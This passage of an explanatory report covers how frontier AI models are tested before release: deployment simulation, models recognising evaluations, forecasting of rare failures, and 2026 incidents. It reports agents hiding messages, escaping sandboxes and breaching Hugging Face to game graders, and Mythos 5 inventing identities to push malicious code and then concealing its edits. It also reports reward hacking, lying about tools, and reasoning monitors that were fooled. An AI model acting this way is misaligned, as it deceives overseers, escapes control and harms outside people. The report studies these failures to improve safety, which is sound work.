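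It is less clear how much this ability changes behaviour. OpenAI reports that awareness of a test has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. *SayDo* (2026) tests models on dangerous tasks, including controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused this difference, because the more obviously artificial tasks may also have been more obviously dangerous. Experiments that directly manipulate the suspicion have produced mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had little effect on the answers of open-weight models.

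A test can be useless as evidence if the model might have recognised that it was being tested. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

More realistic tests help up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that models could barely distinguish AISI's simulated runs of ordinary coding tasks from records of real coding work. But when AISI asked them about its tests for sabotage of safety research, they could tell that these were tests. These tests are probably hard to disguise because ordinary work seldom gives a model a chance to sabotage research.

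### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method, which works as follows.

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the user.
2. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discards the rest.
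3. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. A grading model counts each known kind. OpenAI freezes these rates as its forecast of what will happen after release.
6. After release, the same grading model counts misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the two sets of rates.

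Suppose a user asked the old model to plan a trip and, three messages later, to check whether a museum opens on Mondays. The new model receives the conversation up to and including that question. If it falsely claims to have looked at the museum's website, the grading model records a lie about tools. Because OpenAI chose the conversations at random, the share of replies with such lies is an estimate of how often users would encounter them.

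Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the rest deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 is the best evidence because OpenAI froze it before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes, whereas the forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. OpenAI registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new figures on 20 April, the day before the team began to look at the results, so the final forecast was not made entirely in advance.

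### What the forecasts got right and wrong

A developer deciding whether to release a model would first want to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a standard test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They focused on rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. In the 13 cases where both methods applied, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of that size.

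The simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts is smaller than it looks. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16. Three of the prompts' six failures on the larger changes concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer on that topic in the test, so the prompts predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation would have been right in nine of ten and the prompts in seven. But extremist content did become more common in use, at rates of a few replies per 100,000, and only the simulation gave any sign of the increase.

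Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
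| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lies about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A developer with that forecast could have corrected the fault before any user encountered it. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 would have been about as accurate overall. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and a statistical test found no significant advantage in average error (p = 0.66).

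The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know before release which rates will change, or therefore which forecast to prefer for each category.

The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than the difficult prompts is also fragile. The simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories they share. The version registered before GPT-5.4's release had no statistically significant advantage (p = 0.13), while the version revised in April had a clear one (p = 0.006). Then, having already seen the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and corrected an error in how they had calculated the forecast from the difficult prompts, which left a borderline result (p = 0.047).

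All these comparisons depend on the grading model. The same grader produced both the predicted and the actual rates, so their agreement shows that the simulation resembles real use, but it doesn't show that the grader finds every case. If the grader missed 70% of lies in both, the forecast would still look accurate, even though both rates would be far too low.

### The calculator-hacking error

The worst forecast concerned a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which some OpenAI models used their web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though they had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, where a model learns to earn rewards in training in a way its developers did not intend. The answer may be correct, but the user gets a false impression of how the model reached it.

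The habit appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have exposed the habit before release. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that it is a single example of a fairly common fault.

The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate for GPT-5.4 rose to 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate.

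To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again with GPT-5.4 answering prompts from its own real conversations. This would have reproduced the actual rates if the simulated product had matched the real one, but it did not do so for the categories with the largest errors. The main fault was therefore in the simulated setting rather than in the choice of conversations. They suspect the cause was that the simulation ran the model through different software from that used for ChatGPT, a difference they have since corrected. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

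That explanation is plausible, but it came after the failure, and only a later forecast can confirm that the repair worked. It also means an assessor has to check the simulator as well as the model. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX had a similar fault because they left out the cockpit alarms.

### Whether a model recognises a replay

Replayed conversations have a clearer advantage in hiding from the model that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

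The traditional tests, which included a mathematics competition and standard programming exercises, were easy to recognise. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". AISI's results show that a carefully built test of ordinary coding can be much harder to recognise.

Williams and colleagues also checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for unprompted suspicion that it was being tested. In two groups of alignment tests, the reasoning mentioned an evaluation of the model's alignment in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It discussed oversight more generally in 62% and 76% of the test runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The rates in simulated conversations were all within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

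In that experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had written itself. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation, and the earlier replies may reveal this. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a conversation affected how real it looked to other models. Conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most real to every model they tested. The effect remained even after they replaced up to the last nine messages.

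OpenAI's models probably resemble one another more closely than they resemble Claude. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies. OpenAI found a similar rate of 2.2 after release, so GPT-5.2's traces didn't make GPT-5.4 much more likely to mention one. This measurement would miss a model that recognised a replay without writing about it.

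### Agents that depend on outside tools

Evaluators can judge a chatbot's reply from the conversation alone, but an agent's behaviour also depends on the files, websites and programs it uses. A developer can't easily recreate all of these as they were during the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased agent to live systems instead would risk causing the harm the test is meant to prevent.

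OpenAI's solution is to have a second model imitate the tools. If the agent asks to open a file, the second model supplies what the file would probably have contained. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, with GPT-5.5 taking over from GPT-5.4. They gave the second model the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past requests and responses, and read-only access to some online services.

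To measure realism, the researchers showed another model, the judge, pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulation for the real session in 11.6% of pairs without the extra information and in 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so the judge may have shared the simulator's blind spots and missed differences that a person or a more capable model would notice.

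The record of the original session helps less when the new agent takes a different path from the old one, which seriously limits how well this testing can catch new misbehaviour. The long-running OpenAI model spent an hour looking for a way onto the internet. Earlier models had seldom done this, so old sessions would have held few of the responses it needed. An imitator can invent plausible responses, but whether an escape succeeds may then depend on what the imitator invents.

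Companies that build products on other firms' models have tried a similar approach. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, describe how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with simulated customers and made-up responses from its internal systems. They ran 29 versions of one agent through more than 16,000 simulated conversations before trying the best version on real customers. In the live trial, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points.

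Nubank's simulated scores also rose and fell with the real ones across four earlier versions of an agent, though that is a small sample. The method does not test the bank's actual systems, so it could miss failures that occur when an agent sends a correct request to a faulty database. Nubank was also mainly trying to improve service. Its results show that simulation can eliminate weak candidates cheaply, but they give less reason to think that it would find a rare or dangerous one.

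### Failures that a replay misses

Developers still need to replay many conversations to detect rare misbehaviour. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A developer can replay more conversations without endangering anyone, but generating and grading the model's answers costs money.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. After GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind. OpenAI calculated that this ruled out only kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would recognise any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. Behaviour that looks helpful could appear thousands of times without anyone recognising it as a fault. Sycophancy, which caused the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update,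 is not one of the 20 categories.

Several of the categories also depend on the model's written reasoning. The grader can tell an honest mistake from a deliberate falsehood when the reasoning shows that the model knew the statement was false. This will get harder as models write down less of their reasoning.

Old conversations can't show how people will use a new model. If a new model is the first that can manage a company's accounts, few users will have asked its predecessor to do so. Use also varies from week to week. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its products at the time. The team now thinks it should have used the most recent conversations instead of conversations from a longer period.

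OpenAI simulates only one reply in each conversation. Its early experiments with several replies did not improve the estimates much, but those estimates concerned faults that a grader can see in a single answer. A replay also can't reveal faults through users' reactions, because no user receives the simulated reply. The user who lost spreadsheet data after running ChatGPT's program revealed that fault by complaining.

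A more basic problem for outside assessors is that the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 64% of comparisons, the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to help an outsider decide what to investigate, but not to decide whether to approve a model. WildChat consists of ordinary chats with older versions of ChatGPT, so it may be a poorer guide to other companies' models, and especially to agents.

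### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

A developer might still estimate the risk of a failure that never occurs in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It might usually refuse a prompt but give a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Each prompt therefore has a probability p of causing the failure, and p is higher for some prompts than for others.

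Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then look at the ten highest scores in the test. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, the highest scores often lie close to a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

Here a and b are constants that they estimate from the ten scores. They can then extend the line to predict the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

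Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one in 1,000 chance. If p is the riskiest prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, the line through those two points has −log p falling by a quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time, and the riskiest of a million about 5%. These estimates give the developer a warning even if every answer in the test was harmless.

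Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, though it may be enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. In most of the experiments, they measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every harmful answer would have required a lot of sampling.

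Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers testers need to sample. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of a case. The estimates match those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

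Angell and colleagues' results also show why a few harmless answers are weak evidence that a model is safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For another model, Phi-4, one rephrasing of a request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from under one in a million to 19%. The method requires access to a model's weights, which developers have but outside assessors often lack.

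Extrapolating from a test is safe only if the riskiest prompts in use resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues assumed that they did, and left other cases to later work. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic to predict the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all 11 models.

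The forecast can fail when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that occurs in use. If one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual trick that defeats the model's training, a sample of 1,000 will probably not include such a prompt, and the line fitted to the highest scores will describe only ordinary prompts. The forecast can also fail if the highest scores follow a curve instead of a straight line.

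Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its risks follow the forecast line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 and made the worst failures less likely. But they had to include the rare kinds of prompts in training. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

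### How much of a staged release this can replace

Replaying real conversations gives certification some of the realism of staged deployment without exposing users to the new model. It is best at catching frequent failures, including those nobody thought to test for. It can also catch some failures that would be irreversible in deployment, such as an agent deleting a database, because the database can be simulated. Detecting delayed harms, new uses and users' reactions still requires a real release.

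The forecasts could also make that release safer. A developer can treat each predicted rate as a limit and stop the release if the actual rate goes far above it. GPT-5.4's forecast for calculator hacking implied about 0.3 cases in the first 20,000 replies, but the actual rate implied about seven. Even a rule that tolerated forecasts five times too low would allow fewer than two cases, so a small trial would very probably have exposed the error. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method in a similar way, to track how close the riskiest prompts are to causing a failure and estimate how much longer the release can safely continue.

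Testing a model on real conversations requires an earlier deployment. OpenAI could simulate GPT-5.4 because people had already used GPT-5.2, and any harm in those conversations had already happened. A company launching its first model, or an established company launching a new kind of agent, has no such record. It can use public conversations or simulated users instead, but the results are weaker. A realistic test of its next model will depend on conversations with its first real users.

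## Harm before public release: the Hugging Face breach and Claude Mythos

Pre-release certification ends, and staged deployment usually begins, when a company releases its model. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people while developers and a government institute were still training or testing the agents. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did the most damage.

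### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises that OpenAI used to assess its models' abilities and the safeguards they needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few employees used it, according to the company's technical report on the incident.

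The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could download software from an internal package store. They used the store to leave each other messages and found weaknesses in it that let them reach the internet. OpenAI's two accounts give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began leaving messages in the store during training, then reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team saw examples of both in late May |
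| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store during a hacking test | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Rebuilt the message board, reached the internet by a new route and found 14 exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys | Nobody intervened |
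| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own research machines | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, connect them to the intrusion on 20 July and disclose its role on 21 July |

On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

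The agents were looking for answers to their exercises. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but some had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the grader also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

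Some agents refused to take part. One recognised that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Testing agents one at a time could not have revealed this, which supports Baronchelli's warning about such tests.

This failure had shown itself, and people had noticed it, well before the breach. One team saw the signs about six weeks earlier, and on-call staff investigated an alert two weeks earlier. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The process broke down at the last of the three steps, stopping the failure in time. METR (2026), which investigated alongside the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes the attack as winding down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before the alert that led OpenAI to intervene.

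### Safeguards that were only for customers

OpenAI's products had safeguards that its tests lacked, including instructions to stay within bounds, filters for dangerous requests and an automatic reviewer of risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software from OpenAI's products could cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. A customer's agent might therefore have been safer than the same model inside the company.

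OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors for the investigation, when it already knew what had happened. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and in June they had let the test continue.

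OpenAI has since extended the monitoring and stopping rules of staged deployment to models that no customer can use. It expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI is also isolating risky work more strictly, testing the behaviour of models it will never release, and rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. On 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

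### The wiki posts and the Medicare breach

OpenAI's agents had also built message boards on other people's websites. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 18,000 posts by agents, roughly 17,000 of them on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) explains that the agents were doing timed research tasks and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

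Willison dates the first test edits, on a different wiki, to 11 May. The agents first posted on DSEwiki on 24 May. In June a moderator noticed the posts and began deleting them, and backup pages appeared in response. On 21 June visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the site as a person would, and the posts stopped the next day. This suggests OpenAI's staff found the problem almost three weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

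OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode only on 5 September. CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* cites a Reuters report that company officials had known about it for weeks. OpenAI said it had treated such misbehaviour mainly as a research question to cover in its technical publications, but had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. It promised a framework for deciding what to disclose. Within a week of the first report, the same researchers had found more affected websites, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders without access to the models could thus find misbehaviour by looking for traces the agents had left.

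In another case of late discovery, the Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is unclear whether the agent was in training, under test or in ordinary use, so it is hard to tell which regime could have caught the failure.

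### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

OpenAI's agents had to find a way onto the internet, but UK AISI gave its agents access so that they could download tools. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

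In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented harm.

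The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test itself, but on 28 July its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. At that rate, ten independent runs would have a 90% chance of showing the failure at least once, so finding it required few runs, though it did require unusual conditions. The exercise was very hard, and in some runs faulty instructions made it look impossible to complete by permitted means. Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

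A test that gives an agent real access is itself a deployment. AISI regarded this exercise as an evaluation, but the maintainer was dealing with an active agent that had no misuse filters and nobody watching it. A company running a canary release would at least have monitored it. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, identifies missing monitoring as the common failure in the recent incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, defends AISI's experiment in the same article as reasonable practice, but agrees that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

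AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access and is building monitors that can block their actions as they happen. It ran a later test of GPT-6 Astra, described in the section on OpenAI's models, entirely in simulation. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, so testers can find this kind of misbehaviour without putting strangers at risk.

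### Whether the model believed its victims were real

A model that attacks people in a simulation may be harmless if it attacks only because it knows they are simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility by replaying the exercise in simulated copies. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

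Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any test failure by arguing that the model had recognised the test.

Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

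### What Anthropic's own tests missed

Anthropic had already found similar incidents in its own testing, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* notes that Meta reported one too. Anthropic's assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during hacking tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents, from January 2026. It later searched about 481 million and found no others as severe.

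In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later reran the model from several points in the transcript, editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

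Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audit gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. After the incidents it built one, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, though only after stating that the setting was simulated. A certifier could detect a failure that happens 80% of the time in a few runs, but only if someone had already thought of the test.

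Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Other new monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. A monitor can therefore read everything a model writes and still reach the wrong conclusion, which is a serious weakness for staged deployment.

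### Release to trusted users

Companies sometimes release a model only to users they trust. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the model had found thousands of severe security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations, including Amazon Web Services, access to the model to use in securing software. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the later Mythos 5 is also available only by invitation through this programme, and lacks the safety filters built into its public sibling, Claude Fable 5.

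Glasswing gives a small group the model first so that defenders have time to repair their software before attackers have a similar tool. A canary release also starts with a small group, but its purpose is to limit the harm from faults that nobody has found yet, whereas Anthropic already knew about the ability that made Glasswing necessary.

The users differ too, because those in a canary release should resemble the public. If one in 1,000 members of the public would use a model to attack somebody, a random group of 5,000 people would include about five potential attackers, with an over 99% chance of including at least one. A group of 5,000 security engineers vetted by their employers might include none, so a year without an attack from them would be very weak evidence of what the public would do.

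Trusted users can still establish whether the flaws the model reports are real and how often it goes beyond its instructions during long security tasks. They may notice misbehaviour that an ordinary user would miss. But they will learn little about how the model affects people in distress, or how it behaves in kinds of work they never give it.

Choosing trustworthy users mainly protects against misuse by people. OpenAI's staff did not want to attack Hugging Face, and a careful engineer at a Glasswing partner could also give an agent access that it then abuses. Anthropic put the risk of significant harm from Mythos Preview's own misbehaviour at "very low, but higher than for previous models", as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes.

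### METR's case against relying on pre-deployment tests

In January 2025, before these incidents, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing models just before release does not adequately manage their risks. Such testing suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, employees may secretly misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody gave it. If the company tests the model only after staff have started using it, it is too late to prevent harm from that use.

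METR accepts that pre-deployment tests prevent many harms and wants them to continue. But it wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, before wide internal use at the latest, and to forecast what their next models will be able to do. It also recommends that companies secure model weights, monitor internal use and disclose how they make decisions.

The Hugging Face breach supports METR's warning about unintended goals, but it also shows a limit to earlier testing. The agents attacked during a capability test, so running the same test sooner would only have created the danger sooner. Containment and monitoring have to be in place before such a test begins.

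### The argument against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that holding back a public release may make matters worse. The author calls the view tentative.

The argument starts with AI models that help build their successors. If such a model has bad goals, it may pass them on to a successor powerful enough to take control from people. By the time the successor is ready for release, it may be too late to intervene. Delaying public release doesn't prevent this, because the damage happens inside the company. The delay also widens the gap between the models a company uses and those that everyone else can see. Outside researchers have to study weaker models, governments and the public understand less, and a few companies gain power. The author therefore opposes delaying public release unless the company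 also slows its development and internal use of AI.

Mythos is the main example. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later. The author would have released it soon after training, and expects programmes like Glasswing to provide few of the benefits of a public release.

A wider gap would also weaken staged deployment, because each public release would differ more from the last, and experience with one model would be a poorer guide to the next.

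The post itself raises several objections. Delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short term. Public release also lets competitors use the model in their own research, which the author considers plausibly the biggest drawback. Delaying public release may also be a first step towards delaying internal use. Two commenters put more weight on the danger inside companies. One concludes that companies should delay development and internal use, and the other thinks internally deployed models are much more likely to take control than public ones.

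Mythos Preview is a difficult example for the argument. The author thinks the model poses no significant risk of a global catastrophe. But it had found thousands of severe flaws, and attackers with such a tool could do a lot of damage short of a catastrophe before anyone fixed those flaws. Giving defenders a head start reduces that danger.

The incidents of 2026 support the claim that internal use can be dangerous, but not the claim that earlier public release would help. Releasing OpenAI's research model would not have made the company's tests safer. Disclosing incidents promptly could give the public some of the understanding that earlier release is meant to provide, without giving everyone the model.

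### Why published weights remove rollback

Early release carries a further risk if the developer publishes the model's weights, because people can then get them without stealing them. METR points out that a company can end the risk from outside users by taking a model off its public service, but the weights remain dangerous for as long as someone could steal them.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model, moved its weights to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. It could do this because the weights were in its own systems. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. Those copies keep working after the developer withdraws the model from its website, and a corrected version replaces them only if their owners install it.

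The developer also loses most of its ability to monitor the model, because it can't see conversations with copies on other people's computers. It can't add a filter to those copies either, and users can retrain them to remove the model's refusals. The last two of the three steps needed to catch a failure then depend largely on people outside the developer.

A developer can still stage the release by offering the model through its own service first and publishing the weights only after a long trial. During the trial, the developer can watch for failures and withdraw the model. But the trial can't cover the changes people will make to their own copies, and a thief could end it early by publishing the weights.

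## Approval and staged release in law and in company practice

As of early December 2026, no US law required developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The government had nevertheless persuaded OpenAI to delay one release that summer and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Three proposals in Congress would give it clearer powers, and the European Union already imposes duties on developers of the largest models.

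| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | In force, but voluntary | The government can examine the model for up to 30 days | No duties for developers |
| EU AI Act | In force | The developer tests the model, reduces serious risks and documents the work | The developer reports serious incidents, and the European Commission can restrict or recall the model |
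| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | The developer needs approval, and independent bodies do the testing | The government can block a dangerous model |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | The developer publishes a report by the day of release | The developer reports incidents, independent bodies check its work, and the government can block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government evaluators test the model before internal or public use | The developer reports incidents and is liable for some harms, and the government can halt the model |

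Of these measures, only the executive order clearly treats early release as a separate stage, because it lets the government help choose the first users.

### The executive order and GPT-5.6

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* adds that the agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, the government has 30 days of access before the model goes to other trusted partners, so those 30 days may end well before public release.

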